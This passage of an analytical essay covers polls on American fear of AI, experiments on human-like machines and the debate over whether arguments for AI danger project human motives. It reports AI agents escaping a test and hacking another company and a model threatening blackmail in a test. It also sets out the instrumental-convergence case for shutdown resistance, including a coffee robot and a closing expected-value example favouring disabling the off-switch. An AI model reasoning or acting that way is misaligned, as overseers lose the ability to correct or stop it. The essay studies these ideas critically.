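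The share of Americans who fear AI also depends on what level of perceived risk counts as fear. In the Politico poll, 17% think it almost certain that AI will destroy humanity, 37% see at least a significant risk, and 63% see at least a moderate one. Any of these figures would be a correct report of the poll, but a headline writer will probably choose the largest.

The news had changed too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and at first neither company knew. In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the danger AI might pose to human existence. Hubinger's estimate attracted attention, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI joined Elon Musk in calling for slower development. By 20 September, 69% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed news of AI companies asking for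 slower development and more oversight.

The September polls therefore followed several alarming stories and used different wording from earlier polls, which makes it hard to tell how much the stories mattered. Questions that pollsters repeated are easier to compare, but the results are mixed. Reuters reports that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. This was the highest figure since the question was first asked in March, but the poll had a margin of error of three points. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Yet an Economist/YouGov poll from the same period appeared under the headline *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The warnings may have raised worry about catastrophe more than worry about everyday life.

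AI does not stand out much among ordinary technologies either. In early 2026, 43% of Americans told YouGov that AI had harmed society, while 53% said so of social media. Computers, the internet and smartphones all had much better reputations. People seem able to think badly of a technology that has no ambitions of its own, such as social media.

### Belief without much alarm

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that Jain reports, a quarter thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it among their top two issues. Only 6% of all the voters ranked it that highly. Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives.

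A similar gap appeared among much more familiar risks. In 1978, people who thought a risk was high generally also wanted it reduced more. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant link between the two in 2013. Their participants rated handguns the riskiest item on the list but considered the existing level of risk more or less acceptable. The sample was small, and handguns are an unusual case in American politics. Still, people can evidently think something is very dangerous without demanding much action.

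Survey respondents may also be reporting an opinion about AI more than an emotion. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans in spring how they felt about advances in AI, and let them pick any number of words, 54% picked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". "Cautious" fits someone who has heard that AI may be dangerous and hasn't made up their mind.

Support for action was high when pollsters asked about it directly. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted development slowed but not stopped. It is easy to agree with a pollster, but naming AI as a top issue means ranking it above issues such as prices or healthcare. Jain's poll also came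 before the events of that summer and September, so AI may since have moved up the list.

### Politics and people

Concern that AI will end humanity has risen among American liberals but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Other polls also show a political gap, although its size varies. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

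If more human-like chatbots had caused the rise, we would expect conservatives to have become more worried too, since they had the same chatbots. This isn't decisive, because they might use them less or react to them differently. But politics is a simpler explanation. Trump has played down the danger and presented AI as an economic priority, and people often take their view of a risk from politicians they trust. Climate change has divided Americans along the same lines for years, even though people don't think of the climate as human-like.

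In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The majority is more worried about what other people will do with a powerful tool, and the machine's own motives and feelings hardly matter to that fear. This is quite close to the usual fear of nuclear weapons, where people worry about who might order their use.

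Quinnipiac made people choose between human misuse and autonomous machines, so its figures show which worry is greater, not how many people have each one. The third of Americans who chose autonomous machines is still a large group, and those who chose human misuse may fear the machines as well. CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

Distrust of the people in charge probably feeds both worries. Three quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% of those in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. About half of the Politico poll's respondents believed that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Trust therefore didn't depend entirely on whether people thought the leaders were honest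 about the danger. Someone could easily believe a warning and still distrust the person who gave it, especially if that person is still building the technology.

### How the hazards themselves differ

Ratings and polls compare how people feel about these technologies, but the technologies also differ in what triggers the harm. A nuclear reactor does harm when equipment fails, an operator makes a mistake or a tsunami hits the plant. Someone normally has to decide to use a nuclear weapon, though a false alarm might prompt that decision. A person could direct an advanced AI system to do damage, or the system could do damage while pursuing a goal nobody meant to give it. The two can also combine, as when someone releases a system for a limited purpose and then cannot stop it. An engineered pathogen could escape its makers' control in much the same way.

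Hazards also differ in whether they can adapt to what people do about them. A reactor core cannot search for gaps in its containment building. Bacteria and viruses can get around drugs and vaccines, but only through mutation and selection over many generations, without foresight. An AI system able to plan could notice a safeguard and search for a way past it within a single task. OpenAI's escaped agents are a modest real example of software getting out of an environment meant to contain it. The ability to plan around safeguards makes advanced AI different from every other hazard in the table. People may well describe this ability in human terms, as cunning, but a system needs no pride or resentment to have it, just as a virus needs no desires to adapt.

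A hazard that multiplies is difficult to recall, so it matters whether a technology can reproduce or be copied. Nuclear material spreads but does not reproduce, while genetically modified plants reproduce at the speed that plants normally do. Software can be copied exactly and very quickly, but a large AI model also needs a lot of computing hardware to run, whereas a biological virus needs only hosts.

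There is also less evidence about the dangers of superintelligence than about those of nuclear power or genetically modified food. Engineers have decades of nuclear accidents to learn from, and people have eaten genetically modified food since the 1990s, which is fairly good evidence about its effects on health. The record for AI is short and covers only systems far less capable than a superintelligence, so the absence of disasters so far is weaker evidence about superintelligence than about genetically modified food.

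| Hazard | Who or what starts the harm | Can it adapt to countermeasures? | Does it copy itself? | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Leaders who order their use, possibly after a false alarm | No, though the people using them can | No | Two cities bombed in 1945; accidents and false alarms since, but no accidental nuclear explosion |
| Nuclear power | Equipment failure, human error, natural disaster or sabotage | No | No | Major accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima |
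| Engineered pathogens | Someone who releases one, or a laboratory accident | Yes, blindly, by evolving | Yes, inside its hosts | Natural pathogens have escaped from laboratories; no confirmed epidemic from an engineered one |
| Genetically modified food | Growers and companies, through an unforeseen side effect | Not deliberately, though crops can evolve | Yes, if the plants are fertile | Unapproved maize has entered the food supply; no confirmed pattern of harm to health from approved foods |
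| Advanced AI | People who misuse it, or the system itself | Yes, potentially by planning | Potentially, if it gets access to its own files and enough hardware | Agents escaped a test and hacked another company in 2026; no catastrophe |

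## Does a machine frighten people more when it seems more human?

Polls can show how many people fear AI, but they are poor at isolating which features of a machine frighten them. To test this, psychologists show people different machines, or different descriptions of the same machine, and compare their reactions. If the researchers randomly assign people to versions, a difference between the groups' reactions probably comes from the versions. The results depend a good deal on which kind of human-likeness the researchers vary and whether they ask how creepy or how dangerous a machine is.

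Researchers often give the size of such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If we pick one person at random from each group, the person from the higher-scoring group will have the higher score about 56% of the time when d is 0.2, which is not much better than a coin toss, and about 71% of the time when d is 0.8.

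### Machines that seem to feel

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, but find them unnerving when the likeness is close yet imperfect. He called this dip in liking the uncanny valley. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) noted that few researchers had tested the idea and that their results were mixed. Some researchers thought the effect was caused by odd facial features, and others thought it arose because human-like robots remind people of death. Gray and Wegner suspected that a human-like face unnerves people because it makes them see a mind behind it, particularly one that can feel.

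Both had worked on the survey that separated the capacity to feel from the capacity to plan and act. In their first new experiment, about 120 people from subway stations and dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, watched a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its lifelike face and others saw only the wiring at its back. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), average unease was 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring, a standardized difference (Cohen's d) of about 0.65. People who saw the face also thought Kaspar more able to feel, but no more able to plan. The more feeling they saw in it, the more uneasy they were. Still, 1.77 is mild unease, and the experimenters knew which video each person would watch, so they may have influenced the answers.

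In the second experiment, 45 people read about a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray instead of seeing a face. One group read that it was "like a normal computer, but much more powerful", another that it could "independently execute actions" and plan ahead, and a third that it felt some form of "hunger, fear and other emotions". Average unease was 1.22 for the ordinary computer, 1.36 for the one that planned and 3.27 for the one that felt. The gap between the last two is several times the spread of individual answers, which is unusually large for a psychology experiment. With only about 15 people reading each version, the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is clear.

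In their third experiment, Gray and Wegner replaced the machine with a man. Forty-four people saw his picture and read either that he was normal, that he could not plan or make goals, or that he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear. The man without feelings made people more uneasy (2.88) than the normal man (1.88) or the man who could not plan (1.98). The published effect size, 49% of the variation in unease, must be a mistake, because the test result printed beside it implies about 24%, which is still a substantial effect.

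The man without feelings unnerves people because he is less human than other men in one respect, so it is hard to say simply that people dislike machines for being too human. Gray and Wegner argue that people expect humans to feel and machines not to, and are uneasy when either expectation fails. They think people welcome "robots that do things, but not feel things". If Gray and Wegner are right, the unease may fade as people grow used to chatbots that talk about their feelings. They also accept that mind perception cannot fully explain the uncanny valley, since monkeys seem to react the same way.

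Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern when they described a new generation of robots to people online. Robots that could feel seemed eerier than robots that could plan and control themselves. But robots that could plan seemed eerier than robots described only as tools, so planning unsettles people more than the Delta-Cray results suggest.

People in these studies rated eeriness or unease, and we can find something creepy, such as a waxwork, without expecting it to hurt us or take over.

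### Machines that could pass as people

Research on human groups had found that people want their own group to be different from others and become defensive when another group is too similar. In *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten suspected that human-like robots might cause the same reaction, called distinctiveness threat, by blurring the line between people and machines.

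In their first study, 182 people each looked at photographs of one robot. It was either a plainly mechanical robot, such as a snake-like machine, a humanoid with two legs and visible machinery, or an android built to copy a human body, such as a replica of the novelist Philip K. Dick. Participants then rated four statements about the damage the robot might do, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The averages were 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids. The difference between androids and mechanical robots was fairly large (d of about 0.74). But all three averages were below the neutral point of 4, so even the people who saw androids disagreed, on average, that the robot would do this damage.

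How human the robot looked statistically accounted for the differences in expected damage. People also thought the androids were more able to feel, but this did not account for the differences. This is hard to reconcile with Gray and Wegner's results unless expected damage and creepiness have different causes.

The second study tested the idea of blurring more directly. Fifty-one psychology students, all but two of them women, rated all three kinds of robot and said whether each made the differences between machines and humans seem "increasingly flimsy". Students thought androids blurred the line most, and this accounted for the greater damage they expected from androids. The explanation is plausible, but the students answered both sets of questions in one sitting, and a student who disliked androids might have agreed with any unpleasant statement about them.

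Ferrari and colleagues also compare androids to impostors. In earlier research, gay participants thought that a straight man who claimed to be gay blurred the boundary of their group. An android could similarly blur the boundary of the human group just by looking human, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. But this fear concerns bodies and faces, so it applies poorly to a superintelligence that runs in a data centre and doesn't look human.

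Psychologists distinguish realistic threats, to things such as jobs, safety and resources, from symbolic threats, to a group's identity and values. A warehouse robot can take someone's job without disturbing their idea of what a human being is, while a program that writes moving poems might disturb that idea even in readers whose jobs and safety it doesn't threaten. Ferrari and colleagues' damage scale mixes the two kinds. "The robot seems to lessen the value of human existence" is about identity, but "I think the robot will soon control humans" is about power, and another statement is about people using the robot for evil. Because the researchers averaged the answers, we can't tell whether androids made people worry about human identity or about their safety.

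People can also respond to a threat to identity by changing their idea of what is human. Santoro and Monin found that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, cite this as the "AI effect". People changed their view of chess in a similar way once machines could play it well. People can protect their self-respect this way without believing that machines are dangerous. Someone who decides that friendships are what really matter about people may feel better about AI without changing his mind about whether anyone can control it.

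### Machines that act on their own

A machine can also seem threatening because it acts without orders. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, presented robots to people as either autonomous or not. According to Pauketat and colleagues' summary, the autonomous robots seemed a greater threat both to human safety and resources and to human identity and uniqueness. People who saw them had more negative attitudes to robots in general and were more willing to halt robotics research. Autonomy may threaten people's sense of uniqueness because they thought only humans could make their own choices.

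But autonomy and sentience are easy to confuse. Someone who reads that a robot makes its own decisions may imagine that it also has feelings, or the reverse. Pauketat and colleagues tried to separate the two in four experiments with 2,702 American adults. The participants all read about an imaginary office assistant called Corion, which does calculations and looks things up.

In the autonomous version, Corion acts independently and can switch itself on at any time. When a breeze cools the room, it turns itself on and abandons its calculations to read about wind and heat. The sentient version feels intense pleasure at the breeze and stays happy for the rest of the day. Other participants read that Corion could not do these things. Everyone then read about an afternoon when the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime.

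Participants rated Corion's mind and then answered questions about AI in general. Three were about harm, including whether robots and AIs "may be harmful to future generations of people", and another three were about support for bans on advanced AI developments. The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The other two varied both, so some participants read about a Corion that felt things but could not act alone, and others read about the reverse.

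| Experiment | People | Autonomy and perceived harm | Sentience and perceived harm | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Raised it (d = 0.28) | Not varied | No clear effect of autonomy |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | Raised it (d = 0.32) | Sentience raised it (d = 0.30) |
| 3 | 741 | Raised it (d about 0.24) | No clear effect | Sentience lowered it (d about 0.15); no clear effect of autonomy |
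| 4 | 1,451 | Raised it (d about 0.11) | No clear effect | No clear effect of either |

(The values marked "about" are conversions from the published test results.)

Sentience raised perceived harm only when it was described without other traits, probably because people then assumed the machine was autonomous too. In the second experiment, people who read that Corion had feelings also thought it much more autonomous (d = 1.64), although the description didn't mention autonomy. In the third, people were told whether Corion could act independently, and sentience no longer clearly affected perceived harm. An exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment also suggests that sentience worries people by making a machine seem autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues note that changes in the news could also explain the different results, because the third experiment came after the release of ChatGPT.

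Autonomy seems to matter more than sentience when people judge harm, although the evidence is modest. The effect of autonomy was small in the first experiment and smaller in the larger ones. With a d of 0.11, someone who had read about an autonomous Corion would be more worried than someone who hadn't about 53% of the time. That result was barely statistically significant. The effect of sentience in the same experiment wasn't significant, but the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

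Pauketat and colleagues also report that sentience changed people's reactions more than autonomy did on average (d of 0.90 against 0.70). This average covers every question in the study, including how much mind Corion had, so it doesn't mean that sentience is more frightening. Both descriptions also made people more inclined to think that AIs deserve fair treatment. People may want to protect a machine that can suffer even if they also fear it.

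These experiments found no reliable effect on support for bans, but they could easily have missed a small one. People who thought AI more harmful tended to support bans (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58), but a small rise in worry would produce an even smaller rise in support. A single imaginary office assistant also gives people little reason to change their minds about a global ban.

The Delta-Cray that planned and acted independently hardly unnerved anyone, while the autonomous Corion made people see AI as more harmful. The simplest explanation is that Gray and Wegner measured creepiness, while Pauketat and colleagues measured expected harm. A machine may seem wrong if it has feelings and risky if it ignores instructions. Neither team measured both reactions, so this remains a guess.

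The two capacities may also threaten human distinctiveness in different ways. People traditionally thought planning and self-control set them apart from animals, while feeling sets them apart from machines. An AI with both would leave people with fewer distinctive traits. Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which people found an AI that could both think and feel scarier than one that could do only one of these, but their own experiments only partly supported this.

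### Does it matter how people write about AI?

Critics often complain that journalists and companies make AI sound human by writing that a model "thinks" or "decides". In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording changes what readers believe. Their 815 American participants, none of whom had a background in computer science, answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

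Four groups read neutral articles about either large language models, the systems behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy. The researchers edited each set of articles into a human-like version and a plain version. The human-like version of one article said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 people read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, which the researchers called the Doomsday packet.

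Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₁₀ = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is no effect

BF₀₁ is the inverse of that ratio, so a large BF₀₁ favours no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can distinguish evidence of no effect from inconclusive data. Hou and colleagues treat values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive, above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong evidence.

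When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, BF₀₁ for beliefs about humans losing control of AI was 7.14, meaning the answers were about seven times as likely if human-like wording made no difference as if it made one. How probable it is that the wording has no effect also depends on how plausible an effect was beforehand. BF₀₁ itself depends on how large an effect one expects, and they assumed that a real effect would typically be around an eighth of the width of the answer scale, or half a point on a five-point question. Their evidence is good against effects of that size but much weaker against tiny ones.

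When they pooled the data across technologies, they found at least moderate evidence that wording had no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including who is to blame for harm, whether AI will replace experts and whether it is good for society. The evidence was inconclusive on the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, it was also inconclusive on loss of control (BF₀₁ = 1.94). This result is the closest to the fear of superintelligence, so it would be rash to conclude that wording has no effect there.

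The alarming articles made readers see AI's effect on society as less positive (BF₁₀ = 147,324) and have less faith in safety testing (BF₁₀ = 36.87). The result for loss of control was inconclusive (BF₁₀ = 0.68), even though much of the packet was about it.

A change in the questions may explain this. Before reading, people judged mild statements about control, such as "AI systems are able to influence people's opinions and decisions". Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that humans "may no longer be able to turn them off". Agreement fell in every group, as one would expect, but it fell by only 0.14 points among those who read the alarming articles, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other four groups. Since all the groups started at about the same level, the alarming articles probably increased worry about losing control. The published test did not detect this because it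 compared these readers' later answers with their earlier ones instead of with the other groups' answers.

Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and a language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that people used more such phrases after the alarming articles, but the Bayes factor they print is 2.671, which is inconclusive by their own standard. Either the number or the word "strong" must be wrong. The idea is still worth testing because it reverses the usual account, in which human-likeness causes fear. If alarm leads people to describe machines in human terms, some of the human-likeness in their fears may come from being afraid. That would fit the theory that people look for intentions in whatever they need to predict.

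Hou and colleagues reasonably conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style, but the substance of the alarming articles was itself rather human-like. One article described a test in which the AI model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Blackmail is a very human crime, and changing a few verbs would not make it less so. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether readers would have been as alarmed by a danger with no villain, such as a system that causes a disaster by following its instructions too literally.

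### Human traits that reassure

People sometimes fear a machine because it doesn't seem human enough. *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, by Dong, Conway and colleagues, reports a survey of 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated how much each job requires eight traits, including warmth, fairness, intelligence and imagination. They then rated how much of each trait AI could have at its full potential, and how afraid they were of AI doing each job, from 0 to 100.

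For each person and job, Dong and colleagues counted how many of the eight requirements the person thought AI could meet. If someone thought a care worker must be very warm and that AI can't be warm, that requirement counted as unmet. Fear was about one point lower for each requirement the person thought AI could meet. This suggests that a more human-like AI is slightly less frightening, at least when it has the traits a job calls for.

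The number of requirements met explained only 0.4% of the variation in individual fear (R² = 0.004), so it is almost useless for predicting whether a particular person is afraid of an AI doctor. When Dong and colleagues averaged the answers for each job in each country, the number of requirements met explained 40% of the variation. As in research on dread, averaging removes most of the differences between individuals.

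The country figure needs care, though. It comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not committed to in advance. It also fell from 40% to about 15% when they accounted for some jobs being more frightening almost everywhere. People's views of what a job required explained 28.5% of the variation on their own, while their views of what AI could be like explained almost none. So the 40% may reflect people's ideas of judges and doctors more than their ideas of machines.

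In China, Japan and Turkey, however, fear did not fall as AI met more requirements. These were also the three least fearful countries, while India, Saudi Arabia and the United States were the most fearful. Dong and colleagues don't read much into these exceptions, since a few of 20 countries will depart from a pattern by chance. Another exception is harder to dismiss. People in all 20 countries feared AI judges most or second most, and more than the missing traits could explain. The survey had no questions about why, but perhaps people think a judge should be answerable to other people, or simply don't want a machine to have that much power over them.

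Human-likeness can also reassure people by increasing trust. Yogeeswaran et al. cite findings that people vandalise human-like robots less, and treat them less harshly, than machine-like ones. Reani, He and Bao's *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) studied 1,256 people using an AI system that gave financial advice. Those who found the system more human-like tended to trust it more, and so saw less risk in following its advice. But among people who knew a lot about finance, those who found it more human-like saw more risk. The study compared people who perceived the system differently, so trust may have made it seem human instead of the reverse.

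An older experiment that Reani and colleagues describe may be more relevant to superintelligence. When researchers put human-like eyes on gambling machines, people who felt powerful saw less risk in gambling, and people who felt powerless saw more. Perhaps people find a human-like machine pleasant when they feel in charge of it and threatening when they don't. If this holds beyond gambling, a friendly voice that people like in a phone could frighten them in a system that nobody can switch off.

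Reassurance isn't always good. Someone who follows bad financial advice because a chatbot seemed kind has too little fear. If human-likeness makes people trust a dangerous system, they may worry more about a clumsy android than about a charming program that puts their savings at risk.

### The missing superintelligence

No participant in these experiments met or read about a machine that far exceeded the best humans at nearly everything. Corion is an office assistant that uses its freedom to read about the weather. Kaspar moves around for 12 seconds. Dong and colleagues asked people to imagine AI at its full potential, but in a job that humans already do, within institutions that humans run.

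Human resemblance may matter less once a machine is impressive enough to be disturbing in its own right. Pauketat and colleagues mention a study by Stein and colleagues in which people found a simple algorithm eerie only when it had a human body, but found a complex AI eerie with or without one. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single study and finding a machine eerie is very different from fearing for one's life.

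None of the experiments tested the effect of human motives either. The researchers varied faces, feelings, independence and wording, but nobody compared a machine that resents people with one that is indifferent to them. Corion changes its goal from sums to wind, which is a kind of autonomy, but it never wants revenge or power. The experiments therefore provide little evidence for or against the critics' claim that people fear a rival with human motives.

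The experiments were also short, and reading a few rewritten pages is unlikely to undo the influence of films about robot revolts that someone has watched since childhood. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that human-like language could have a larger effect when people meet it every day. Years of ordinary conversation with chatbots could instead weaken the effect by making an artificial voice seem dull.

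A better test would describe the same superintelligence in four versions, varying whether it resents its makers or has no feelings about them, and whether people can shut it down. If the resentful version frightened people much more even when they could shut it down, human motives would explain much of the fear. If people feared both versions equally when nobody could stop them, the resentment would add little to the fear. The researchers would have to ask separately how creepy people find the machine and how much harm they expect it to do, and check that readers of the unfeeling version had not assumed it held a grudge.

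## Do the arguments for danger depend on giving machines human motives?

None of the experiments tested whether human motives make a machine more frightening. But the critics mainly object to the arguments for danger, and we can check those without an experiment by removing the human motives and seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

### The charge of projection

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) that people who expect a superintelligence to enslave us have confused intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, which doesn't supply the goal itself. In his view, humans combine intelligence with a desire to dominate rivals and amass resources only because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. A machine designed by engineers doesn't have that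 history, and Pinker knows of no law by which intelligent agents "must turn into ruthless megalomaniacs".

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue much the same in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 opinion piece for *Scientific American*. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight for dominance but don't make it want dominance. Female Asian elephants are intelligent but live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans, also intelligent, live largely alone and do not seek dominance. Males of both species fight over mates, so Zador and LeCun suspect that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. We might never have thought that an intelligent machine would want to rule us if we had descended from orangutans.

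In a short post, *Lemoine Syndrome*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that people evolved to read one another's minds and are misapplying that ability when they fear that an AI will "want" to avoid being unplugged. In his view, the AI wants nothing and only follows its users' orders, "even when the algorithm runs amok". He concedes a good deal with that last clause, since many of the people he criticises are worried about an algorithm running amok.

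The writer Venkatesh Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, goes further and calls special fears of AI nonsensical, like fear of ghosts. He accepts ordinary fears, such as AI misreading X-rays or crashing cars. He thinks people take a trait they dimly perceive in themselves, such as consciousness or general intelligence, and imagine a machine with a "super" version of it. They see a Go program look many moves ahead, conclude that it has more intelligence, and then assume that its sentience and intentions are growing too. Rao points out that by this measure a printed bus schedule "thinks" a thousand moves ahead. In his view, talk of a superintelligence has no clear meaning unless the machine has experiences of its own.

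The bus schedule is a good answer to careless extrapolation, but the requirement of experience seems too strong. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) borrows the risk researcher Olle Häggström's example of a heat-seeking missile, which needs no emotions to hit its target. Rao comes close to inferring that a machine cannot pursue anything because it cannot feel, an inference that the research on mind perception makes tempting.

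In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) accuses technologists of projecting their companies, rather than their primate instincts, onto superintelligence. He discusses Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields so that it can pick more. Chiang says this AI behaves much like a technology start-up, which grows as fast as it can and crushes its competitors without regard for what it breaks. He writes that a superintelligence could just as well be a benevolent genie or a mathematician absorbed in theorems nobody else can follow, but that people in Silicon Valley imagined "no-holds-barred capitalism" because that is what they knew.

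Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He notes that a fusion power plant would resemble a star, yet nobody concludes that fusion plants are impossible. He also argues that anyone can make up an explanation like Chiang's, for example that physicists believe in black holes because superstar physicists suck up their universities' resources. The worry also began outside Silicon Valley. Alexander traces it to Bostrom, at Oxford, and to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Wiener's example of a ruinous bottle factory is decades older than either man's work. As some of Alexander's readers complained, these points show that Chiang's reasoning is bad, but not that AI is dangerous.

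Chiang's comparison can also support the other side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares AI to fossil fuel companies. Nobody founded them to endanger humanity, but they did damage by pursuing a fixed objective, profit. A company is made up of people with human motives, so it is imperfect evidence about a machine that has none. But it suggests that something can do great harm in pursuit of a goal without anybody in it wanting the harm.

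### Would a machine that ruins everything be stupid?

Pinker has a separate objection to scenarios in which an AI does harm without malice, such as flooding a town because its goal was to maintain the water level behind a dam, or turning all matter, including us, into paper clips. He calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but misunderstands its instructions. He argues that balancing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker intends are part of intelligence itself, so engineers could not build an intelligent system and forget to include them.

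The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), gives Bostrom's version: a system of almost any intelligence could "in principle" have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Russell's example is a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver. The idea goes back to David Hume, who thought that we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but not, by itself, to decide what to want. Because the thesis is only about what is possible in principle, it allows for a highly intelligent system whose only final goal is to make paper clips, but it doesn't establish how likely anyone is to build one.

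Pinker accepts the thesis that goals are separate from intelligence. In *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (Future of Life Institute, 2020), he calls it a "fancy-schmancy" name for Hume's distinction, and his own case against the will to power depends on it. But if the thesis is right, a system whose only goal is to make paper clips has made no error of reasoning, and it is hard to see why pursuing a single goal must be stupid. Russell complains in the same conversation that Pinker uses "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would wish, and Pinker goes on to call a powerful optimiser with a single goal "self-evidently unintelligent".

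Pinker's objection works better against a system that misunderstands its instructions than against one that understands them but isn't moved to follow them. People often understand a purpose without being moved by it. Those who know why evolution made sex pleasant still use contraception. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they expect a superintelligence to know exactly what its operators meant, but worry that it won't care.

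Pinker also doubts that anyone would give a machine just one goal, since even a car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine. Russell answers that several goals still amount to one ranking of possible futures, and the danger is that the ranking leaves out something people value. Adding goals reduces the number of omissions, but a powerful system might exploit those that remain.

The part of the objection about foolish engineers is harder to settle because it concerns people. Russell and LeCun argued over it in a 2019 Facebook thread, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks years earlier, after the bad effects became clear. Russell took this as proof of his point, because a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were right,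 since Facebook had made the mistake and was able to correct it. But its software could not anticipate and prevent the correction, and the case for danger depends on what happens when a system can.

### Staying switched on as a means

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom a few years later argued that a machine may resist correction whatever its final goal is. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Resources and staying switched on are useful for so many ends that agents with very different goals would have reason to seek them. Money, for example, helps a person open a bakery or fund a revolution. So even if Pinker is right that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, a machine might still take control because control is useful.

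In the 2019 debate, Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human nearby can switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If there is any chance that the human will switch it off, the best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that the robot has "no hatred, no desire for power" and no built-in survival instinct.

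Pinker offered two counterexamples. His iPhone takes no steps to stop him dropping it in a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony. The iPhone shows that complex machines need not protect themselves, but instrumental convergence is about systems that can foresee a threat and act to prevent it, and a phone doesn't plan. The bee fits the thesis, because we should expect an agent that values survival only as a means to give up its life whenever that serves its goal better.

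The people who make this argument sometimes describe it in human terms. Russell writes that a machine will have "those emotions anyway, as subgoals", but a subgoal isn't an emotion. It lasts only as long as it is useful, while a frightened person may cling to life even with no goals left to pursue. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton concluded from one chatbot's behaviour that such systems "want to survive like we do". A listener who heard only that phrase could fairly accuse him of projection, but when the magazine asked whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, he gave the argument about subgoals.

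### A worked example

Suppose an AI system has one task and will complete it with probability 0.9 if it keeps running. The probability that its operators will switch it off before it finishes is 0.3. The system scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and it chooses the option with the higher expected score.

If it allows the operators to use the switch: (1 − 0.3) × 0.9 = 0.63

If it prevents them: 0.9

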